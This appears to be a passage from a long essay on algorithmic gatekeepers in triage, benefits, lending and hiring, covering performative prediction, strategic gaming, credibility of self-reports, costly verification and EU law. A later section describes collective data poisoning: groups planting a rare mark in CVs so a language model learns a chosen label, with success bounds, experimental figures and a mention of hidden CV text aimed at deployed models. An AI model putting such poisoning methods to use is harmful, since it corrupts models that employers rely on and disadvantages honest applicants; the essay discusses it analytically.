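The formula for the agency's new weight assumes that the agency eventually learns what each claimant truly needed. Real gatekeepers often learn this only about the people they accept. A lender, for example, sees whether its borrowers repay but not whether the applicants it rejected would have.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how far retraining can mislead a lender that sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepts. In the paper's simplest example, every applicant would repay, but only one in ten has a feature the model happens to favour. The lender accepts only those applicants and sees all of them repay. Retraining then raises the weight on the feature to the highest value allowed. If the lender could see everyone's outcome, it would set the weight to zero. Nobody changes their behaviour,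 so the whole error comes from the missing outcomes.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the refused applicants in the data. For each one, the lender sets a lower and an upper limit on the chance that they would have repaid, and fits the model against the worst case within those limits. In lending experiments, this worked almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. The method depends on how well the lender can set the limits. A lender that knows nothing about the people it refuses has to allow any chance from 0 to 1, which makes the guarantee weak. The guarantee would also be weak for a triage tool that gets no data on what happened to the patients it sent home.

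### Learning about people and steering them

A gatekeeper can become more accurate by learning, which means fitting its rule better to how people behave now, or by steering, which means getting people to behave more predictably. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two by evaluating a new rule first on the current data and then on the data it produces. The agency's gain from lowering its weight from 0.68 to 0.59 comes entirely from steering, because the change raises its error on the existing reports from 0.318 to 0.330.

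To discover that 0.59 is better, the agency has to try it or predict how claimants will respond, and a trial means paying some people the wrong amount. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a way to run fewer trials. After one trial, the agency can calculate how every other rule would have performed on the same reports. If it also knows the most that a change of rule could alter people's reports, it can work out how wrong each calculation might be and discard the rules that would be bad even allowing for that error.

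Sometimes a gatekeeper knows enough about its applicants to avoid this kind of search. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) makes this point about traffic forecasts, where a forecaster can model how drivers react and use that model to improve the prediction. The survey notes that the framework covers many problems that have more practical solutions of their own. The Kenyan researchers used one when they measured how hard gaming was for each participant before choosing their rule.

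Steering people also makes it harder to learn from them. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that affect both the people in the data and the wider population to which the model will later apply. In the worst case, the people in the data behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite, so the model looks accurate on the data its owner can check. The paper finds a basic trade-off between changing a population and learning from it, and illustrates this with data on job training, which agencies assign partly using predictions. However, it also finds that retraining on data the model has already distorted can improve the guarantees about how well the model will work on new people.

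How much an institution can steer people depends on whether they can go elsewhere. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure called performative power, the average amount an institution could change people's data by changing its algorithm. In a simple model of competition, a monopoly has the most power, and two firms that offer identical services have none, because people would leave either firm rather than change their data to satisfy it.

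Steering can do harm even when it improves accuracy. Performative risk counts wrong decisions, but not the effort people spend on getting the right one or, if the data cover only those who apply, the people who give up. A benefits agency could lower its error by making the form so long that only claimants with obvious needs finish it. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the usual assumption that everyone is perfectly rational makes matters worse for applicants because, among a broad class of assumptions about behaviour, it leads to the "optimal" rules with the highest social burden. A designer who wants to judge a rule by the behaviour it produces therefore has to decide which behaviour is good, because a measure of accuracy cannot determine that.

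### Rewarding changes worth making

Where people can improve, the most attractive answer is to choose a rule that they can pass most easily by improving. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) analyses when this is possible. Its main example is a teacher who sees only a test score and a homework score. A student can study, which raises both scores, cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet.

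Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to both a student's test score and homework score, while an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test score alone and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework score alone. Studying is the slowest way to raise either score, but if the teacher weights the two equally, an hour of study adds 2 points to the final grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. Studying remains the best choice as long as neither score counts for more than two thirds of the grade. If only the test counts, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 3 points and an hour of study by 2.

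Now suppose an hour of cheating or copying adds 5 points. The student can replace an hour of study with 24 minutes of each, get the same two scores, and have 12 minutes left over. This works whatever the weights are, so no choice of weights can make studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the general test. A rule can induce a kind of effort only if people cannot replace it with other effort that does at least as well on every measure and takes less time. They also prove that if any rule that rewards higher scores can induce the effort, a weighted sum of the scores can too, and they give an efficient method for finding the weights.

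An employer can use the same reasoning. Learning to program helps a candidate with both a coding test and questions about past projects, while memorised answers help with only one of them, so the employer has reason to use both and let neither dominate. This stops working if faking becomes easy enough, which could happen if a tool writes convincing answers for applicants. The employer also has to know roughly how much each kind of effort achieves, and candidates have to understand what the employer rewards. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the analysis to people who may not fully understand the rule or which of their actions affect which results.

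### Why the designer needs to know what causes what

Knowing which effort counts as improvement can be the hardest part. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) imagine a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects, which anyone may help to write. If past records show that good engineers contribute more, there are two possible explanations, and the records can't tell the company which is right. Contributing may make people better engineers, in which case a rule that rewards contributions will raise applicants' skill. Or skilled people may simply enjoy contributing, in which case the rule will produce more contributions from people who are no better at the job.

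Miller and colleagues define the improvement a rule causes as the average change in people's true quality when they respond to it. They prove that anyone who could always find a rule that causes improvement could also tell cause from effect. Suppose two traits, A and B, are linked, and people can change only A. If some rule would still improve B, then A affects B; otherwise, B affects A. Repeating this test for every linked pair would identify all the causes, which is generally impossible from records of past behaviour alone. The designer therefore needs an experiment or some outside knowledge.

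Intuition is a poor guide to the behaviour a rule will produce. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding staff for punctuality does not raise productivity, though it sounds as if it would. Dropping every feature that is only a symptom of quality is not enough either. A test score does not cause skill, but a rule based on the score can still make people more skilled if studying is the easiest way to raise it. The designer has to know both what causes quality and how hard each kind of change is for the applicant.

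*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) objects that sorting the features a gatekeeper sees into causes and symptoms is sometimes meaningless, because people usually change them through actions that nobody observes. One candidate's contributions may rise because the candidate practised for a year, and another's because a friend did the work. The same feature then reflects improvement in one case and gaming in the other, so an employer can't classify each line of a CV once and for all. This objection doesn't refute Miller and colleagues, whose definition depends on what happens to true quality.

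Improvement can still be a realistic goal. Miller and colleagues stress that their proofs do not rule out causal research, and an employer is well placed to do some. It could encourage a randomly chosen half of its trainees to contribute to open-source projects, then see whether that half became better engineers than the rest.

### Settings where the underlying fact should not change

This view fits hiring and credit well because the applicant and the gatekeeper can both gain from a real change. A candidate who learns a skill is more useful to the employer and usually better off. A borrower who pays down debts to qualify for a loan is safer to lend to. A rule that applicants could not influence would miss the chance to encourage such changes, and the social burden of preparing to meet a rule that they can influence is partly an investment.

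In triage and benefits, people qualify by being ill or poor, so the definition of improvement, read literally, can count making yourself worse off as improvement. A patient who stops taking a medicine to qualify for an urgent appointment has changed the underlying fact, and so has a claimant who turns down extra shifts to stay below an income limit. Both now meet the criteria honestly, and a model that approved them would be making accurate decisions. But each has done something worse than exaggerating on a form, which would not have affected their health or income.

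A rule may also lead people to avoid help they need. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite the political scientist Virginia Eubanks's account of a tool that a child welfare agency used to estimate the risk to children. The estimate depended partly on a family's past use of public services, including food stamps and public housing. Eubanks argues that this could lead families to avoid those services for fear of being labelled high-risk. This is an argument about an incentive, not a measurement of how many families responded to it. Still, a designer who tested only the tool's accuracy on past cases would have no reason to look for the problem.

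Searching for a rule that rewards improvement is of little use to these gatekeepers. The view is more useful as a reason to look for harmful responses to a rule, both before and after it takes effect. Better reporting is the behaviour that a clinic or benefits office can usefully encourage. Patients have a reason to use a thermometer if the triage form gives weight to a measured temperature, and claimants have a reason to keep their payslips if the benefits form accepts them.

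## The view that people should be believed unless a check contradicts them

A claimant with payslips can prove what they earn, but a patient in pain often has no similar proof, so the outcome depends on whether the clinic believes them. On this view, the clinic should believe patients unless evidence about a particular patient contradicts them, and it should spend money on checks instead of discounting what everyone says.

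The clinic's cut-off of 9 shows why people hold this view. With that cut-off, the clinic turned away ten honest patients with urgent problems. It had no evidence against any of them, and refused them because of what other patients had done.

### What disbelief does to an honest speaker

The usual name for this kind of complaint is testimonial injustice, from the philosopher Miranda Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). It occurs when a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about the sort of person the speaker is. Fricker's main example is the trial in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, where a white jury disbelieves Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. The verdict ruins Robinson, but Fricker argues that the disbelief is itself a wrong because it treats him as less than a full source of knowledge.

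Havi Carel and Ian James Kidd argue in *Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare* (2014) that ill people are especially exposed to epistemic injustice, since others tend to assume that illness makes a person confused or over-emotional. Patients may also struggle to describe an experience in terms that a clinician treats as relevant. This does practical as well as moral harm, because only the patient knows what the pain feels like and whether it is getting worse.

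Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, extends the argument to software. American prescription drug monitoring programmes record the controlled drugs each patient receives, and some use machine learning to turn those records into a score for the risk of opioid misuse. Burns, in a commentary on the argument, describes the conflict that can arise when the score indicates a high risk, the patient says the opposite, and the doctor has to decide how far to trust each. Pozzi thinks a doctor is not justified in believing a patient less because of the score. BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) gives three reasons. Doctors may defer to a score because a machine produced it, a tendency known as automation bias. The score may rest on spurious correlations, which can misclassify disadvantaged patients in particular. The harm can also be widespread, because many doctors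 use the same system.

The journalist Maia Szalavitz described one such error in *Wired* in 2021. A patient with severe pain had a high score, apparently because the database had counted drugs that vets prescribed for her dogs.

How much weight a score deserves still depends on its accuracy. A doctor who ignored a score that reliably predicted overdoses could let a patient die. Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk* reports discouraging results from the first external evaluation of a different score, one developed by the health-records company Epic. Those results are a reason to distrust Epic's score, but a more accurate score could deserve more weight than the patient's word.

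### Three ways to doubt a report

Arguments about credibility often run together three things a gatekeeper can do:

- It can apply a uniform discount. The clinic subtracts two points from every pain score because patients in general exaggerate.
- It can apply a group discount. The clinic subtracts two points only from patients in one part of town, because its records suggest that they exaggerate more.
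- It can doubt an individual. The clinic questions one patient's report of a high fever because the thermometer at reception shows 37°C.

These differ in how an honest person can respond. The patient with the normal temperature can explain that they took paracetamol an hour ago. A patient whose report is discounted because of their group has nothing to explain, since the clinic has no evidence about them in particular, and they can't easily leave the group. Anyone can get round a uniform discount by adding two points to their report, but that would be dishonest.

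The group discount comes closest to what Fricker describes, and it can be unfair even when the clinic's figures are right. Suppose 60% of patients exaggerate in one district and 40% in another. If the clinic discounts reports only from the first district, it penalises the 40% there who are honest and believes the 40% in the other district who exaggerate. Depending on the group, this may also be unlawful discrimination.

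An opioid score is harder to classify. It looks like evidence about an individual because it uses the patient's own prescription history, but the interpretation of that history is based on patterns among other patients. Someone who has seen four doctors in a year may be collecting drugs, or may have a condition that three of the doctors failed to diagnose. A score based on the number of doctors would be the same in both cases, but phoning the doctors could show which is true. The rule "believe people unless a check contradicts them" protects people only if a check means evidence that would probably look different if the person were telling the truth. Otherwise a gatekeeper could count any statistical suspicion as a check.

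### Whether a uniform discount accuses anyone

One answer is that by discounting every patient's number equally, a clinic is only interpreting it correctly. If every patient adds two points, then "9" means 7, and a clinic that subtracts two has understood them. Similarly, when most referees write "outstanding", an employer takes "good" as faint praise without thinking that those who write "outstanding" are liars. The receiver in Kartik's model discounts claims for the same reason.

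Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice supports this answer up to a point. It requires prejudice and excludes innocent errors, in which a hearer with good evidence misjudges an honest speaker. A clinic that discounts every patient's report by the same amount need not be prejudiced against anyone. By this definition, an honest patient it turns away has had bad luck but has not suffered testimonial injustice.

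The other answer starts with the patients who do not share the convention. Of the thirty people at the clinic who report a 7 or an 8, twenty have added two points and ten have added nothing. The average exaggeration is therefore about 1.3 points, and the best estimate of severity for someone who reports a 7 is about 5.7. But everyone who reports a 7 has a true severity of either 5 or 7, so the estimate, though correct on average, is wrong for every one of them.

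Listening to a person also differs from reading an instrument. Richard Moran argues in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that someone who tells you something gives you their word and takes responsibility for its truth. A thermometer does neither. A clinic that treats a patient's answer purely as a reading to correct is not taking the patient's word, even if nobody there suspects the patient of anything.

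The first answer is convincing when nearly everyone inflates and everyone knows it, which may be true of references. It is much less convincing for a patient who answers truthfully the first time they open a triage app, because they have had no chance to learn the convention. The discount may not accuse them of lying, but it still underrates their symptoms because other patients exaggerate. If the clinic announced that it subtracts two points, more patients would add two points to their reports. It would do better to give honest patients a way to show that their reports are true.

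### How a few checks can keep everyone honest

Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, work out the least costly way to apply this view when several people want a prize that only one can have. The person awarding it can check claims at a cost but can't charge for the prize, as with a research grant or a job at a fixed salary.

Suppose a clinic has one urgent appointment and two patients, A and B. Each patient knows how much they would benefit, on a scale from 0 to 100, but the clinic knows only that every value is equally likely. Both patients want the appointment, however little it would help them. Before deciding, the clinic can examine a patient to learn their true benefit, but it counts each examination as a loss of 8 points.

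If the clinic never examines anyone, both patients will claim 100. The clinic can then do no better than choose at random, and the average benefit will be 50. Suppose it instead examines whoever reports the higher number, and gives that patient the appointment only if the examination confirms the report. Lying no longer helps, so the clinic learns which patient would benefit more. The average benefit rises to 66.7, or 58.7 after subtracting the cost of the examination.

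The clinic can do better by making one patient, A, the default, whom Ben-Porath and colleagues call the favoured agent. If B reports less than a cut-off, A gets the appointment without an examination. If B reports more than the cut-off, the clinic examines whichever patient reported the higher number, and that patient gets the appointment if the report is true.

To find the best cut-off, imagine that B reports exactly 40. The clinic can give the appointment to A unseen, for an average benefit of 50. Or it can compare the two reports and examine the winner. The larger of A's benefit and B's 40 is 58 on average, and subtracting 8 for the examination leaves 50. The two options are equally good, so 40 is the right place for the cut-off. In general, if *t* is the default patient's unknown benefit and *c* is the cost of checking them, the cut-off *t\** solves

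average of *t* = average of the larger of *t* and *t\** − *c*.

If values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this becomes *t\**² = 200*c*, so a cost of 8 gives a *t\** of 40. The formula is this simple only because both patients cost the same to examine.

| Rule | Average benefit to the patient chosen | Average cost of examinations | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine nobody | 50.0 | 0 | 50.0 |
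| Always examine the higher report | 66.7 | 8.0 | 58.7 |
| A is the default unless B reports above 8 | 66.7 | 7.4 | 59.3 |
| A is the default unless B reports above 40 | 65.6 | 4.8 | 60.8 |

Compared with examining the higher report every time, the best rule gives up about 1 point of benefit and saves 3.2 points on examinations.

Neither patient can gain by lying under this rule. Suppose B's true benefit is 20. If B says so, A gets the appointment. If B claims 90 and A reports less, the clinic examines B and discovers the lie. If A reports more than 90, the clinic examines A, and B still gets nothing. When B reports below 40, A gets the appointment whatever A says. When B reports above 40, A could win with a false claim only by reporting more than B, and the clinic would then examine A.

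The clinic never examines more than one patient, however long the queue is. With ten patients, the highest benefit among them averages about 91, or 83 after subtracting the cost of one examination. The other nine also have reason to be honest, because the clinic would examine anyone who lied their way to the top of the list.

Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that a more elaborate procedure can't do better on average. Every optimal procedure is a rule of this kind or a random choice among equally good ones. Since A and B look identical to the clinic, it can toss a coin to decide who is the default without doing worse on average. The proof assumes that the clinic knows how benefits are distributed and that one patient's benefit reveals nothing about another's. Bayrak et al. (2022) relax those assumptions in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* and ask which rules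 do best in the worst case. In the settings they study, rules with a default patient are still optimal.

In this model, a liar loses only the appointment. If the clinic can also impose a penalty, it can check at random and examine fewer people. Suppose an appointment is worth 1 and getting caught exaggerating carries a penalty of 4, perhaps a longer wait next time. If the clinic checks a fraction *q* of high reports, exaggerating has an expected value of (1 − *q*) − 4*q*, which is negative once *q* is above one fifth. Among the sixty patients, only the twenty urgent ones would then report a 7 or more. The clinic would need just over four examinations on average, compared with thirty when half the patients were exaggerating.

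However, when honest mistakes are common, as they are in SNAP, a penalty designed for liars would also hit people who had misread the form. Insurers face a similar problem when the law lets them cancel a policy over a false statement. The threat of a penalty also works only if people know about the checks and respond sensibly to them, and the evidence on how people misread decision rules gives some reason to doubt that they do.

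### What checks cost

The obvious objection is that checks cost money. In the example with two patients, the best cut-off rises with the cost of an examination, from 20 when it costs 2 points to 60 when it costs 18. If an examination costs 50 points or more, the clinic should never examine anyone. In the model, it should then ignore what patients say and choose one at random, because patients can lie without penalty and their reports therefore carry no information. Real patients are partly honest, so their reports contain some information, and discounting what they say may work better than a lottery. When checks are too expensive and exaggeration is common, believing everyone also harms patients, because scarce appointments go to people who could have waited.

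Ben-Porath and colleagues' basic model assumes that a check does the applicant no harm, but someone with chest pain may get worse while waiting for an examination, and a claimant may miss a rent payment while looking for a document. A gatekeeper can sometimes grant the request first and check afterwards. This works better for monthly payments than for appointments, because an agency can stop future payments but can't take back an appointment that has already happened.

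Checks also intrude on people's privacy. A gatekeeper needs only the report to discount a claim, but may need medical records or bank statements to check it, and some people would rather have their claim marked down than hand those over. The rule with a default patient limits the intrusion because the gatekeeper checks at most one applicant. Letting people choose which evidence to offer can limit it further.

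Some people are also harder to check than others. Suppose B's medical records are abroad, so that examining B subtracts 20 points instead of 8. If A remains the default, B now has to benefit by 12 points more than A to win a comparison. The clinic would do better to make B the default, because it saves the most by not examining the patient who is hardest to examine. But this creates a new reason for input shaping because, as Ben-Porath and colleagues point out, people gain from making themselves harder to check if that can make them the default.

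Their rule can also bring back the group discount, because the default tends to be someone whose likely benefit is higher or less uncertain. If one group of patients benefits more on average, its members are more likely to get an appointment without an examination, while members of other groups have to pass one. A clinic that objects to judging people by their group would have to choose the default patient by lot and accept a somewhat worse average result.

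### What European law gives applicants

European Union law does not generally require a gatekeeper to believe people, but it gives them some ways to challenge its decisions. Under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. An automated decision can rely on health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

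The word "solely" might not exclude every gatekeeper that only advises. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover a triage score that staff almost always followed.

The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and human intervention a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that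 negotiations over the final law come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies in December 2026.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of the gatekeepers discussed here: tools that filter job applications, systems public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, and systems for triaging emergency patients. It also lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a human can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias, the first of Pozzi's concerns.

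Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. Systems already in use when the rules start to apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* calls this exemption a structural gap. A private employer could keep using an old screening tool indefinitely if it did not significantly change the design.

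Article 86 of the Act gives people a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that rely on the output of most systems on the Annex III list, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must explain what role the AI played and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also covers decisions in which a human played a real part. The 2026 regulation did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to the Annex III list until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right yet.

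Neither law specifies how much weight a gatekeeper should give people's reports about themselves, unlike US disability rules, which try to do this for symptoms. A clinic in the EU could subtract two points from every pain score and still comply with both laws. If it turned a patient away, an explanation under Article 86 could at least reveal the subtraction, and the patient could then offer evidence that the original score was accurate.

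## The view that shaping one's input can be legitimate

People who defend input shaping think that much of what gatekeepers call gaming only cancels out the gatekeeper's own adjustments. For example, a patient who learns that the clinic subtracts two points from every pain score could add two next time. The patient would then end up with the score they should have had, though the clinic would call this gaming.

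### When gaming does harm

In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) use "gaming" as a neutral word. Their example is someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps a fitness tracker to the dog in order to look healthy. But they also count taking a crash course before a college entrance exam as gaming, and they suspect that people call the same conduct cheating when the poor do it and shrewd when the powerful do.

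Bambauer and Zarsky judge gaming by its effects on autonomy, accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Gaming gives people some control over how others judge them, but it usually makes decisions less accurate and wastes effort. It also favours people with information, money or few scruples, at the expense of everyone else. Bambauer and Zarsky don't rank these values, and they point out that countermeasures do harm too. A gatekeeper that follows the advice to give less weight to whatever is easy to manipulate will rely more on facts people can't easily change, such as their postcode or occupation, and this may shift its errors onto people in poor neighbourhoods.

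In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue that gaming does harm only when it makes the information a worse guide to what the decision-maker wants to know. Often it has no effect, because people can't change the relevant fact or would lose more than they gained by changing it. An applicant who learns that a shop prefers tall shelf-stackers can't make herself taller, though she can now argue that short people are better at filling the bottom shelves.

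Sometimes a false input even improves the decision. Suppose a court wants to detain only people who are likely to be violent, but its software predicts whether they will be arrested again for anything. A defendant who is at risk of committing only a minor drug offence falsely denies having an addiction. The software's prediction is now wrong, but the court correctly releases her. Cofone and Strandburg call this strategic error correction. Their more sympathetic example is a job applicant who changes their name to avoid a racial bias that the software learned from past hiring.

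Cofone and Strandburg conclude that gatekeepers overstate the threat of gaming, sometimes to avoid scrutiny. Their conclusion is more convincing for credit histories than for self-reports. They expect false reporting to matter little because gatekeepers can use records from third parties, but nobody else keeps a record of a patient's pain. They also observe that people can already tell from a question on a form that the answer counts. That is a good argument against keeping rules secret, but it doesn't follow that exaggeration is harmless.

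### Four defences

Someone who shapes their input might say they were translating a true case into terms the system can read, correcting a rule they knew was wrong, defending themselves against an unjust refusal, or only doing what all their competitors do. All four defenses are open to the objection that when places are scarce, anyone who gets a place by exaggerating takes it from someone honest.

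Translating one's experience into the employer's vocabulary is the easiest kind of shaping to defend. A shop worker who writes "cash handling and staff scheduling" instead of "did the till and the rota" tells the employer nothing false and makes a relevant fact easier to find. A rival who loses the interview as a result loses only the advantage that the shop worker's poor wording would have given them. It is still unfair that some applicants know the vocabulary and others don't, which is a reason to offer more people help with it.

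Correcting for bias can also be defended against the objection. If a biased rule would have given the place to a weaker candidate, the applicant who gets round the bias takes back something the rival had no good claim to. But the applicant has to know how wrong the rule is. A patient who adds two points is correcting the score only if the clinic subtracts two; otherwise the patient has jumped the queue. Most people who expect a refusal can persuade themselves that the rule is unfair, and participants in the Kenyan phone experiment often guessed wrongly about what the app rewarded. The defence is much stronger when it rests on evidence of bias against a group than on one applicant's suspicion.

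van den Boom (2026), in *The right to game AI-systems*, makes the case for self-defence. Where an insurer or a welfare agency hides its rule and the official routes of complaint fail, van den Boom argues, gaming is a legitimate way to contest the decision. The proposed right is deliberately speculative, and the paper illustrates it with an imaginary dashboard that shows drivers how each habit affects their insurance premium. A driver who responds by braking less sharply has probably become safer, so the example supports openness better than it supports exaggeration. van den Boom also accepts limits. Claimants who learn the amount below which an insurer doesn't investigate, and inflate small claims to just under it, are abusing what they know.

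Exaggerating in self-defence may harm bystanders. Suppose the clinic with sixty patients has only twenty urgent appointments. It starts with the highest reports and draws lots among patients who report a 7 or an 8. As before, twenty patients who could wait have exaggerated into that range. If all twenty urgent patients honestly report a 7 or an 8, forty people compete and each has a 50% chance. If ten of the urgent patients instead protect themselves by adding two points, the clinic sees all ten. The other ten urgent patients then compete with the twenty exaggerators for the remaining ten appointments, so their chance falls to one in three.

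On average, the ten who defended themselves gain five appointments. About 3.3 of these would otherwise have gone to people who could have waited, and about 1.7 to urgent patients who told the truth. The clinic makes fewer mistakes overall, seeing 13.3 urgent patients on average instead of 10, but an honest patient who now goes unseen is still worse off.

Exaggerating to match competitors is defensible if everyone really does exaggerate. If one referee writes "good" while all the others write "outstanding", that candidate ranks too low, and a stronger word corrects the ranking. No honest rival loses out, since all the rivals are exaggerating, and readers who know the convention aren't misled. But applicants can rarely see what others wrote, and each one who exaggerates on the assumption that everyone does makes exaggeration more common. At the clinic, half the patients were honest, so a patient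 who exaggerated because "everyone does it" would have been wrong about thirty people.

### When nothing is rationed

The objection is much weaker when a benefit goes to everyone who qualifies, because approving one claim then doesn't mean denying another. A doctor who overstates a patient's symptoms so that an insurer will pay can likewise say that no other patient has lost a place.

Taxpayers or policyholders still pay, but the cost is spread among them. Bambauer and Zarsky note that less accurate credit scoring leads to tighter credit for borrowers in general, and an agency that notices widespread exaggeration may start discounting honest claims. These harms are real, but they are hard to trace to any one claimant who overstated a genuine need. They can also be worth accepting. Bambauer and Zarsky compare some gameable rules to the biblical law that farmers must leave dropped crops for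 the poor, since a system with a little slack can help people whom a strict one would miss.

None of this helps a claimant who doesn't qualify, since a false claim is no truer for having no rival.

An agency might offer a disability benefit to people who can't cook a simple meal. Its guidance counts people as able to cook only if they can do it safely on most days, but the form has just one short box for the answer. Rosa and Martin both write, "I can't cook for myself."

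Rosa has a tremor. She manages to cook on two days a week, but on the others she would risk scalding herself. Her claim that she can't cook is an exaggeration in everyday speech, but it is correct under the guidance, and the agency might have wrongly refused her if she had written "sometimes". Martin has a bad back that keeps him out of the kitchen about one day a month. The same claim from him is also an exaggeration, but it will lead the agency to wrongly conclude that he can't cook on most days.

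Rosa and Martin used the same sentence, but only Rosa's counts as translation rather than deception, because only hers leaves the agency with a true belief about the fact that decides the claim. A gatekeeper can't detect this difference from the wording, however good it is at reading. It could replace the box with a question about how many days a week the person can cook safely, so that Rosa would have no need to exaggerate.

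### Shaping data as a group

An applicant can change their own CV, but one CV has almost no effect on the rule a model learns from thousands. A group can have more influence on that rule. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) reverses the usual roles in strategic classification, so that people predict how a firm will learn from their data, rather than the firm predicting how people will respond to its model.

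Suppose a fraction *α* of the people in the training data agree to alter their data in the same way. The firm then trains on a mixture:

training data = *α* × the group's altered data + (1 − *α*) × everyone else's data.

The group might want the model to associate an unusual mark with a label such as "software developer". Members put the mark in their CVs and attach that label. The group's success is the share of CVs that later get the label when someone adds the mark to them. If a fraction *ξ* of ordinary CVs already contain the mark, and the firm's model is the best possible one for its data, then even in the worst case

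success ≥ 1 − *ξ*(1 − *α*)/*α*.

If one ordinary CV in a thousand has the mark, a group making up 1% of the population is guaranteed about 90% success and a group of 0.5% about 80%, while a group of 0.1% has almost no guarantee. If one in a hundred has it, the group must make up about 9% of the population to be guaranteed 90% success. A small group can succeed with a rare mark because its members supply nearly all the marked examples the model learns from.

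Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested whether a group of people could steer a model by altering their own CVs in its training data. They used nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers and a language model that tagged each CV with computing skills. The group marked its CVs with an unusual small dash after every twenty words. When the group could change both text and labels, it controlled the model's output with fewer than 125 altered CVs, under 0.5% of the training data. When it could change only the text, altering about 10% of the CVs that already had the target label was enough to make the model include that label, but not to make it reliably the model's first choice. The dash works only if the firm trains on CVs that contain it, whereas hidden text in a CV can target a model already in use.

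Getting people to join is also difficult, because outsiders may share the benefit. Suppose joining lowers a member's payoff by 0.2, full success is worth 1, and outsiders get half the benefit of whatever the group achieves. A self-interested person then joins only if the group is already succeeding more than 40% of the time. Until then, someone has to pay or persuade people to join.

Later research looks at more complicated conditions. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) describes collectives whose members pool their data to estimate their influence in advance. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) shows how several groups can help or obstruct one another. Two groups that use the same mark add to each other's numbers if they want the same label, but weaken each other if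 they want different ones.

*Test-Time Collective Action* (Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager, 2026) describes a way for groups to correct a system's errors without the firm retraining it. Members pool what they learn from querying the system, then make small changes to their own inputs so that it classifies them correctly. In tests on images, this closed most of the accuracy gap for the categories the system handled worst. But the method would presumably also help a member who named a false category.

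The mathematics doesn't determine whether a group's aim is fair. The dash carries no information about anyone's skills, so using it to get a tag is clearly gaming. But Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues also show how a group can train a model to ignore a feature, such as a demographic one, which fits the defence of correcting a bad rule. Some groups act together without misreporting anything. Bhange and colleagues cite the #DeclineNow campaign, in which DoorDash delivery drivers collectively turned down low-paying orders to raise the pay the system offered.

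Shaping one's input doesn't always harm outsiders much. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports that when music listeners coordinated their playlists to promote an artist, other users' recommendations stayed largely the same. Other artists might lose more, since a recommendation list has a limited number of places.

### Helping someone write an application

On this view, a language model helping someone with an application should translate freely but refuse to deceive. The requested sentence alone doesn't show whether the model would be translating or deceiving, so it should ask about the facts first. If Rosa says she can cook safely on two days a week, the model can write that she can't do so on most days. If Martin says he has one bad day a month, it should tell him that the sentence he wants would mislead the agency. The model usually can't check either answer, but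 treating every claimant as a suspect would be unreasonable.

The other defences justify less. The model can leave out a photograph or a date of birth that might trigger bias, but it shouldn't invent experience to offset bias that is only suspected. After an unjust refusal, it can help with an appeal and its supporting evidence before anyone considers exaggerating. The excuse that everyone exaggerates is especially suspect when a model relies on it, because inflating thousands of applications helps make it true. The model's users could also shift the data that gatekeepers train on, as an organised group does, without having agreed to act together.

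Refusing all help with wording would also disadvantage some claimants. Bambauer and Zarsky expect wealthier and better-educated people to be better at working out complicated rules. A model that explains what a question is really about and finds the true facts that answer it gives some of that advantage to a claimant who has never seen such a form before.

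## How people learn what an AI gatekeeper rewards

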